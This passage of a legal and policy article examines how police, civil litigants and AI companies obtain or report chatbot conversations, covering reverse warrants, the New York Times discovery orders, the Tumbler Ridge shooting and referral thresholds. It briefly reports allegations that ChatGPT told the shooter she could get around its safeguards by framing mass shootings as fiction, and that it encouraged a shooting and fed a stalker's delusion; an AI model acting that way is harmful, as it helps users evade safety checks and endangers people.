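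The second part is harder. Kagan wrote that Location History was not truly shared in the sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it". Someone who writes to ChatGPT does want OpenAI's system to use the message to produce an answer. A government lawyer could argue that writing to ChatGPT is closer to handing a bank a check than to carrying a phone that records its own position. The best reply is that the user wants a machine to process the words but does not want the company's staff to read them. The same is true of someone who uploads a photograph to Google Photos, one of Kagan's examples of ordinary phone use.

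In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, a former prosecutor argues that users have no privacy interest in their chats because companies train models on them. Police might make the same argument. But Google also used Location History to improve its apps, and the Court acknowledged this without holding it against Chatrie. The panel that Perkins Coie describes raised a more troublesome objection for assistants with connectors, which is that a court could find it less reasonable to expect privacy if a request passes through several companies' agents and plug-ins.

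The government will probably need a warrant to read a known user's chats, and OpenAI's policy already requires one. *Chatrie* gives much less guidance on whether a judge may approve a search that starts from a prompt and covers every account.

The company can find the user's name only by searching what everybody wrote. Police might argue that such a search barely touches anyone else, because the company's computers scan the logs and investigators see only the matches. They could add that a name is basic account information, which they can normally get with a subpoena. But if police ordered a landlord to open every tenant's diary and report who had mentioned a certain street, few people would think that only the tenants he reported had been searched.

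Appeals courts may accept some reverse searches and reject others. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. Laperruque and Ringrose describe several standards that judges might adopt instead. The strictest would require probable cause to suspect everyone in the results. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser one at oral argument, which would require only that everyone in the area was likely to be a suspect or a witness.

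Kavanaugh's standard would help police less with searches of prompts, because asking ChatGPT about bank vaults doesn't make someone a potential witness to a robbery, as standing outside the bank does. The Maine warrant would probably satisfy even the strictest standard, because the description fitted one account and there was good evidence against its owner. A search for everyone who had asked about fingerprints would not meet that standard.

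Investigators would lose useful evidence if courts forbade the broader searches. In Virginia, Google's data gave police a suspect after witnesses and cameras had failed to. A suspect who uses Tor may leave no internet address to trace, so an account that can be matched to a real name is valuable. Chats can also supply evidence of intent. In the case over California's Palisades Fire, prosecutors alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. But police already had a suspect in that case, so it supports ordinary warrants more than reverse ones. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often even geofence warrants work, though police have used thousands of them.

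Because of the good-faith exception, a defendant might persuade a court that a prompt search was unconstitutionally broad and still be convicted. Early cases will therefore depend heavily on which warrants magistrates sign and whether companies refuse to comply. No second reverse prompt warrant appears to have become public since *Chatrie*, but the Maine warrant stayed sealed until October 2025, and others may be sealed now.

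### How often governments ask

The table shows government requests to OpenAI. The figures come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and, for 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page, except for the early 2025 row, which is an estimate that assumes steady growth between the periods before and after it.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
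| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 (estimate) | about 113 | about 31 | no estimate |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose about 18-fold in two years, only partly because the number of users grew. In late 2025, when it had 800 million weekly users, OpenAI received about 0.4 requests of all kinds per million users over the half-year. In early 2026, with about 900 million, it received 0.9. These rates are rough because the number of users changed during each period.

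OpenAI still discloses content from very few accounts. In late 2025 the total was 84, or about one for every 9.5 million weekly users, up from 17 a year earlier and 11 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests in late 2025.

Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests how quickly a new technique can spread once police know that a company will comply. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, geofence warrants made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn.

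OpenAI does not list reverse searches separately in its counts, so a warrant that required it to scan every user's chats could appear as a single request. EFF has asked companies to publish the number of such bulk orders. Secret national security orders are in a separate count. Police also often get chats by searching a phone without going to OpenAI, whose figures would not include those chats. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers the passcode and permission to search the phone, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that describes "a growing number of Americans" whose chats have come out in court.

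Anthropic receives far fewer requests. It reported none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests, seven of which led to disclosure, and seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. OpenAI does not publish a count of preservation requests, although such a count would show how many people investigators may be about to pursue.

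The companies word their promises differently, which could matter in a dispute. OpenAI promises to disclose content to American police only with a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. Anthropic gives a search warrant as an example of how an agency may request content, and EFF has said it could be more precise. Anthropic's policy is firmer in another respect, since it promises to challenge or reject overly broad demands and encourages agencies to go to the customer first. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves open whether a subpoena could be enough to obtain a conversation with Grok.

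OpenAI and Anthropic say they notify users of government requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI says it notifies users before disclosing anything, which gives them a chance to object in court. In a reverse search, OpenAI may not know whom to notify until it has searched everyone's chats.

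## The New York Times order: millions of chats in a civil lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other newspapers and groups of authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan had combined 16 of them by January 2026. ChatGPT's users are not parties to the case, but their chats became evidence because the newspapers want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles and competes with them for readers. During discovery, the stage before trial in an American civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other without needing probable cause.

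### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its chat logs. Wang refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws, but never said whether it would. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. According to beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the newspapers had argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are likely to delete the chat afterwards.

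The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most software that businesses had built on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. Every plan for individuals was covered, including the paid ones.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The company still had to store some chats from April to September 2025, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period probably starts in April, before the order, because chats deleted in the preceding 30 days had not yet been erased. A small legal and security team at OpenAI can access the stored chats. In its last update, in October 2025, the company gave no date for erasing them.

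### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

OpenAI compresses old chats and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It has to decompress the chats before it can search them for newspaper articles. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample but disagreed on its size. By OpenAI's account, the newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The newspapers asked the court for 120 million in July, then accepted 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more.

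The newspapers wanted a large sample because the chats they were looking for are rare. They and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their articles. The table applies that estimate to each proposal.

| Proposal | Conversations | Expected number related to the newspapers' articles |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, May 2025 | 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 |
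| Newspapers, July 2025 | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |

If a random sample contains 200 such chats, the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 14%. With 1,200, the margin falls to about 6%. The newspapers' experts would also receive about 17,000 to 100,000 unrelated chats for each relevant one in the sample of 20 million.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that the chats were "randomly sampled" from December 2022 to November 2024. But in court, OpenAI (2025) said that the newspapers had chosen nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata that it gave them. Both accounts can be true if the newspapers chose at random. OpenAI had to preserve chats that users had tried to delete, but according to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left these out, along with temporary chats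 and those of business customers.

In October 2025 the newspapers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI replied that it had offered to search the sample, not to hand it over. It proposed to look for agreed search terms and for runs of words matching the plaintiffs' works (n-gram matching), and to produce only the chats it found this way. Automatic classifiers would describe the rest by topic, so that nobody on the plaintiffs' side had to read them.

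### Why the court ordered all of them

Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce all 20 million chats, regardless of what the parties had agreed. She noted that a California judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records in a music publishers' copyright case, and asked why OpenAI relied on that case for its sampling formula but not for its outcome. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample, so the California court never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for it. The distinction is fair, but it also means that Anthropic offered its users' chats without a dispute over their privacy.

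Under the federal rules, discovery must be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. Chats that copy articles are plainly relevant. Wang found that the other chats are too, because they are relevant to OpenAI's main defense, fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. If people use ChatGPT to catch up on the news, that could count against OpenAI even if ChatGPT copies no sentences, but it could help OpenAI if they mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets.

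On proportionality, Wang called the users' privacy concerns "sincere" but thought three safeguards addressed them: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the court's protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on an insider-trading case in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls until a judge had limited it to relevant calls. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports Stein's reply that ChatGPT users, unlike people on a tapped telephone, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that he also found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least intrusive method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's.

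Nearly six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court gave much less weight to a user's choice to turn on a feature. But *Chatrie* does not undo Stein's ruling, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a newspaper that sues a company.

OpenAI's alternative would have protected users better, and Wang and Stein could have examined it more closely. Matching runs of words is a good way to find copied articles but is worse at finding paraphrases, and the newspapers would have had to let OpenAI, which they were suing, sort the remaining chats by topic. The court could have let the newspapers' experts test the classifiers on a smaller sample before deciding whether they needed all 20 million chats.

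OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because the Times had kept its own employees' chats with OpenAI's models out of the case, partly by invoking journalists' right to protect their sources. Other people who used ChatGPT for investigative reporting might have needed the same protection, but they had no lawyer in the case to argue for it.

### Whether removing names is enough

OpenAI's software removed names, contact details, identifying numbers and passwords. The company told the court that the software was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. The message about the lease contains no name, address or number, and the software would leave "I haven't told my husband I've seen a lawyer" as the woman typed it.

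OpenAI cited a famous failure of this approach. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. In Wen and Li's experiment with masked interviews, models still named many of the people, which suggests that identifying people has since become much easier.

The risk may be lower here than with the AOL searches. AOL grouped each user's searches under a number, so the reporters could combine clues from many searches. The 20 million conversations are a small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI had stored, so if the newspapers chose them at random, most users would have no more than a few chats in the sample. One long conversation can still identify its author, particularly if it contains a résumé or a draft of a complaint to an employer.

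The other reason is that few people are allowed to read the chats. The newspapers' outside lawyers and their hired consultants have access, and the authors' lawyers obtained an order for the same sample. OpenAI says it uses access controls designed to keep the lawyers and consultants from copying or printing chats irrelevant to the case. The protective order forbids them to disclose the material or use it commercially. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, said he could not imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. The Times went further in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, saying, "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk."

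A consultant who reads about a stranger's miscarriage intrudes on her privacy even without knowing her name, and every additional group with access is another that a thief could try to trick. But the limits on who may read the chats protect her more than deleting names does, because the person most likely to recognize her message is her husband, and he is not allowed to see it.

### The 88 million and the dispute over redaction

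On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Both date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They may therefore contain more copied articles than the later chats. With the first sample, the orders cover 108 million conversations. Wang told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details from the new collections, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to discuss users' privacy at a confidential conference.

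According to a Ukrainian article on the dispute (Sizov, 2026), the newspapers allege that OpenAI had assembled the larger collection before the Times sued, and had used it internally to measure how often ChatGPT copied other authors. If so, OpenAI had already turned chats that users wrote for their own purposes into anonymized research material. Hardly any of those users could have known that a court might later order OpenAI to share the collection.

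On July 9 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they call obstruction. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (The New York Times, 2026), they allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the chats they had selected, and blacked out so much of the 20-million-chat sample that it became "unusable". O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the newspapers also say an employee's testimony contradicts two years of claims about how hard the data were to search. OpenAI denied destroying data in an earlier round of the dispute. No ruling on the July motion appears to be public.

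The complaint about redaction exposes a weakness in the court's reasoning. Wang and Stein treated the removal of identifying details as a safeguard that would do little harm to the plaintiffs' case. But newspaper articles are full of names, dates and places, and software that removes them from a chat may also remove the evidence that ChatGPT copied an article. Removing less would preserve the evidence but leave more of the users' details visible.

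OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a timeline that runs to October 2026, confirms that the company complied with the order for 20 million chats but leaves out the 88 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. The newspapers may therefore need the chats for some time.

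### When an opponent wants one person's chats

The people in the Times sample are not involved in the case, and nobody is looking for them by name. In a divorce or an employment dispute, the other side knows whose chats it wants and can ask that person for them directly. That person generally has to hand over any relevant chats, as with e-mails, and deleting them once a lawsuit is likely can bring a penalty.

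A litigant can also request chats from the provider, though this is harder. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas and court orders only from a state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for Northern California, or through a California court that has adopted an order from elsewhere. The request should identify the account, for example by its e-mail address, and state the dates and kind of records sought. OpenAI says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where this is legal and appropriate. If the account belongs to the opposing party, OpenAI may object until the litigant has exhausted the options for getting the records directly from that party. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents e-mail providers from giving message contents to private litigants on a subpoena alone, and the same rule should protect chats if courts accept that the act covers them.

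The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases from the two years before August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, lawyers for Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued the companies, alleging that their platforms had made him addicted and harmed his mental health. In one chat, he had asked what his father meant by telling him he would get a million-dollar settlement and asking what would make him happy if that didn't. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome, but they show how an opponent can read a confused question as a sign that the plaintiff is after money.

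Two legal rules keep some preparation for a lawsuit secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan held that neither rule covered a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner already had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to work through possible defenses and later gave his lawyers the results.

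Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to the authorities. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because the lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

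A magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in which the plaintiff represented herself with help from ChatGPT. He refused to make her hand over her chats, which he treated as work product. A party usually loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so he did not count her use of it as disclosure to another person.

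The facts explain much of the difference between the two rulings. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and did not involve them. Under the Heppner ruling, someone who hires a lawyer and then asks ChatGPT for a second opinion may have less protection than someone who could not afford a lawyer. The woman who asked about her lease had already seen a lawyer. If her divorce went to court, a judge who followed Rakoff would probably let her husband's lawyer obtain the question, though neither ruling binds other courts.

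### Proposals for an AI privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order in June 2025 by calling for an "AI privilege", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025) recounts. The argument for such a privilege is that people now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a doctor, lawyer or therapist, that many cannot afford one, and that they may not ask at all if they fear a court will read the chat.

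However, the existing privileges come with duties. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose the right to practice. OpenAI can use chats for safety reviews, training and advertising. Lawmakers could reasonably require a company to give up some of those uses before they make its customers' chats privileged.

A broad privilege would also help providers in court. By November 2025, OpenAI faced at least half a dozen lawsuits alleging that its models manipulated or harmed users. A family could waive the privilege for its own relative's chats but not for other users' chats, which might show that ChatGPT had behaved the same way many times and that the company knew. The family's lawyers could not study those chats, even though OpenAI still could.

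A privilege would not have helped the teenager much either. People who sue over their mental health often have to disclose their therapy records, because the other side is entitled to test the claim. A privilege would also not protect chats that a thief steals or a spouse reads on an unlocked phone. Kriger's criticism of OpenAI points to a remedy that would cover those cases too: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." Businesses with zero-retention agreements already have that protection, so OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve under the order.

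## Tumbler Ridge: when the company watches conversations and decides whether to call the police

The prosecutors in Maine and the newspapers in New York had to ask OpenAI for chats, but a provider can also pick out a conversation itself and take it to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI considered reporting the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse, including the planning of violence, had flagged the account. The chats had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned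 the account and told nobody outside the company.

Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, and found the second account only after her name became public.

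In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia have since filed dozens of lawsuits in California, alleging that the company was negligent.

### How a chat reaches the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the procedure in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system flags an account, and human reviewers then decide whether its owner has broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Banning someone takes less evidence than reporting them. In June 2025 the reviewers found enough evidence for a ban but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

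OpenAI has since loosened that threshold. Reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the danger as imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account if the company discovered it today.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. The letter does not mention any attempt to recheck accounts that reviewers had banned for violence under the old criteria, which OpenAI could have done without scanning anyone else's chats.

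Anthropic's procedure appears similar. Florida investigators wrote in an arrest report that its platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content and passes severe cases to a human team. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. However, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for referring cases to the police.

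### Pressure to report more

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting, and the government threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Canada would need legislation to turn these promises into a duty to report.

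Christakis (2026) explains in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that the US rules on emergency disclosures also govern referrals. These rules permit a provider to report a danger to life but don't require it to. Federal law does require a provider that finds child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, but it doesn't require the provider to look for it.

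Lawsuits could create a duty to warn where legislators have not. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also announced a subpoena to the company over the attack.

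A stalking victim's suit in California could be harder for OpenAI to answer, because it alleges that the company had specific warnings. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI shut down the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that human reviewers looked at the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting.

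Since 1976 California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Plaintiffs may ask courts to extend that duty to chatbot companies. But OpenAI's reviewers, unlike therapists, haven't met the person they are assessing and have to rely on an automated warning and some text. If courts punish companies for failing to report threats but never for reporting mistakenly, cautious legal departments will refer doubtful cases to the police.

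Some users, by contrast, object to companies reviewing their conversations. Two filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

AI companies' reports to the police have already led to arrests. In August 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described a plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The next Florida case was less clear. On September 26 a woman in Lee County allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a day later that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. She later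 said she used AI like a "diary", according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026) counted at least three chats that had reached the police since August.

Prosecutors charged the woman under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting. The law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A paper diary in a drawer would not qualify, but prosecutors could argue that a chat does, because Anthropic employs people to read chats that its software flags. On that argument, the company's monitoring both reveals the private outburst and helps make it a crime.

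OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than the 146 requests for content it received from governments in the first half of the year. Although the periods differ and a referral may contain less than a full chat history, OpenAI now seems to contact the police about what users have written more often than the police contact OpenAI.

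### A good classifier and a billion users

Almost no one who writes to an assistant about violence is planning any. To use invented numbers, suppose a provider has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence and hint at it in their chats. Its classifier flags 95% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everyone else.

Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. Under a loose rule, they refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users. Under a strict rule, which requires signs of a definite plan, they refer 30% of the flagged planners and 0.01% of the others.

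| Group | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Referred under the loose rule | 855 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Referred under the strict rule | 285 | about 100 | 74% |

The classifier is right about 99.9% of users, but it flags more than 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take about 167,000 hours. Under the loose rule, the company would then report roughly 12 harmless people to the police for each planner. Under the strict rule, it would avoid reporting most of those harmless people but miss 715 of the 1,000 planners. Van Rootselaar's account did not meet a strict rule for referral to the police.

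OpenAI makes around 800 referrals a year, much closer to the 385 under the strict rule than to the 10,855 under the loose one. Nobody knows how many users are planning violence, so this doesn't show that most of its referrals are right.

The assumption that reviewers clear 99% of harmless users under the loose rule may also be too optimistic, because reviewers see only chats that the classifier has already flagged as threatening, such as a murderer's confession in a draft novel. People who do plan violence can also present their plans as fiction. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

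### Prevention, false reports and searches without a warrant

The case for reporting is strongest when only the company knows about a possible threat, because the police cannot ask a judge for the chats of someone they have never heard of. Almost eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting, long enough for a police visit or a doctor's appointment. Nobody can know whether either would have prevented the deaths, but OpenAI's decision not to report removed that chance. The ban itself achieved little, since Van Rootselaar carried on with another account.

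A mistaken report can do serious harm too. Suppose the woman who asked about her lease had also typed "I could kill him" after a quarrel with her husband. If officers came to the house and explained why, he could learn about the chat and then about the lawyer. Sending armed officers is also dangerous in itself, and Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one of three episodes that show what is at stake in referrals.

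Other people may stop confiding in assistants once they hear of such police visits. Some of them will be frightened or suicidal users who had told no one else, and an assistant might have persuaded them to call a helpline. It is hard to measure how many people would stop. The people most determined to plan violence could switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company is watching.

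The legal objection is that the police receive material without the warrant they would otherwise need. American courts generally hold that the Fourth Amendment does not cover a search that a company makes on its own initiative. But if the government orders the search, the company may count as its agent, and the amendment would then apply. A law requiring providers to report what they find would therefore be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to scan every chat.

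Canadian law is broadly similar. Lee (2026) explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that police usually need a judge's order to obtain stored messages, but privacy laws let companies volunteer information in some situations. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, sees a strong argument that the Charter of Rights protects chats against unreasonable searches, though no appeals court in Canada appears to have settled the question.

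Neither side can prove its case with the figures now public. Christakis found the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals "almost entirely outside public view". OpenAI gave its figure of over 200 without a breakdown or an earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous or whether referrals are rising. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of its referrals that proved mistaken. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027. It would help if they included how many accounts its software flags, how many its reviewers refer, and what the police found.

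Companies can also respond in ways that do less harm when they misjudge a user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would restrict details about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age" and that ChatGPT may end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake is annoying, but it doesn't send police to their home.

### The order to unseal the chats

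Outsiders may soon be able to judge what OpenAI's reviewers saw in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in Northern California to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026. She found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records, and called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the messages.

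OpenAI had cited the police investigation to justify the seal, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy. It had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed the seal, and Corley found the reference too vague. The user had died, and Corley added that in more than a month no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

OpenAI's remaining argument was that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers from disclosing what users write. Corley answered that OpenAI had the burden of showing that the act applies to ChatGPT and had not met it. This is narrower than a ruling that the act does not apply, so another judge could reach a different view after fuller argument.

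If courts decided that the act does not cover chatbots, chatbot users would lose its limits on what providers may give to private litigants or volunteer to the police. OpenAI could then refer conversations to the police more freely, subject mainly to its own policies and other privacy laws.

Corley allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. They cover advice on making explosives and other weapons, and some names withheld for safety. She refused to hide sexual content, because the plaintiffs' case depends partly on how ChatGPT answered someone who had said she was a minor with mental health problems. She set December 8 for the release of everything except the weapons material, and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for sealing that part.

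### If the company cannot read the chats

Some providers now process chats inside hardware meant to hide the text even from them, and Christakis points out that such a provider cannot step in to prevent harm. If Van Rootselaar had used a service like that, OpenAI's staff would not have had the chats that led them to debate calling the police in June 2025. The chats would also have been much harder for a court, a hacker or a curious employee to obtain.

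The wording of a reporting law would determine whether such designs remain legal. A duty to report threats that a company learns of would rarely apply to a provider that cannot read the chats. That gives companies worried about lawsuits a reason to adopt the design and legislators a reason to object to it. A duty to look for threats would either forbid the design or force the provider to add an exception that sends flagged text to its staff. Users flagged by mistake, a million of them in the invented example, would also lose their privacy.

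A classifier inside the protected hardware could do part of the monitoring without human readers. It could make the assistant refuse a request, suggest a helpline or end the conversation, and no text would leave the hardware. But it could not call the police without breaking the promise that nobody else reads the chat. Encrypted messaging apps partly avoid this problem because the person who receives a threat can show it to the police, but when someone confides a plan to an assistant, no other person has received the message and can report it.

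## Intelligence and national security powers in China, the United States and Britain

Evidence that police take from a chat log usually comes out in court, as it did in Maine. Intelligence agencies rarely need a trial, and the laws they use often forbid the provider from telling the user anything. These laws are public, but there is very little public information about how agencies apply them to assistants.

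| Power | Who can use it | Who approves | Whom it covers | Does the user learn of it? | Publicly known use on assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence and data laws | Police and state security agencies | Officials, not an independent judge | Anyone whose data a company holds in China | Usually not | Allegations about DeepSeek, without published proof |
| US Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | A secret court approves yearly procedures, not each target | Foreigners outside the United States | Almost never, unless prosecutors use the data in court | None |
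| US national security letter | FBI | A senior FBI official | Anyone, including Americans | Rarely, because the letters usually come with a gag order | Somewhere from 0 to 99 secret demands of all kinds to Anthropic in 2024 |
| British technical capability notice | Home Secretary | A senior judge acting as a commissioner | A company, which then needs a separate warrant before it hands over a person's data | No | None; the one confirmed notice went to Apple |

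### DeepSeek and Chinese law

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, reached the top of Apple's American app chart in January 2025. It told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data, including prompts, uploaded files and chat histories, on servers in China and might share that data with the authorities to comply with the law. American providers reserve a similar right, but Chinese and American authorities differ in what they can demand.

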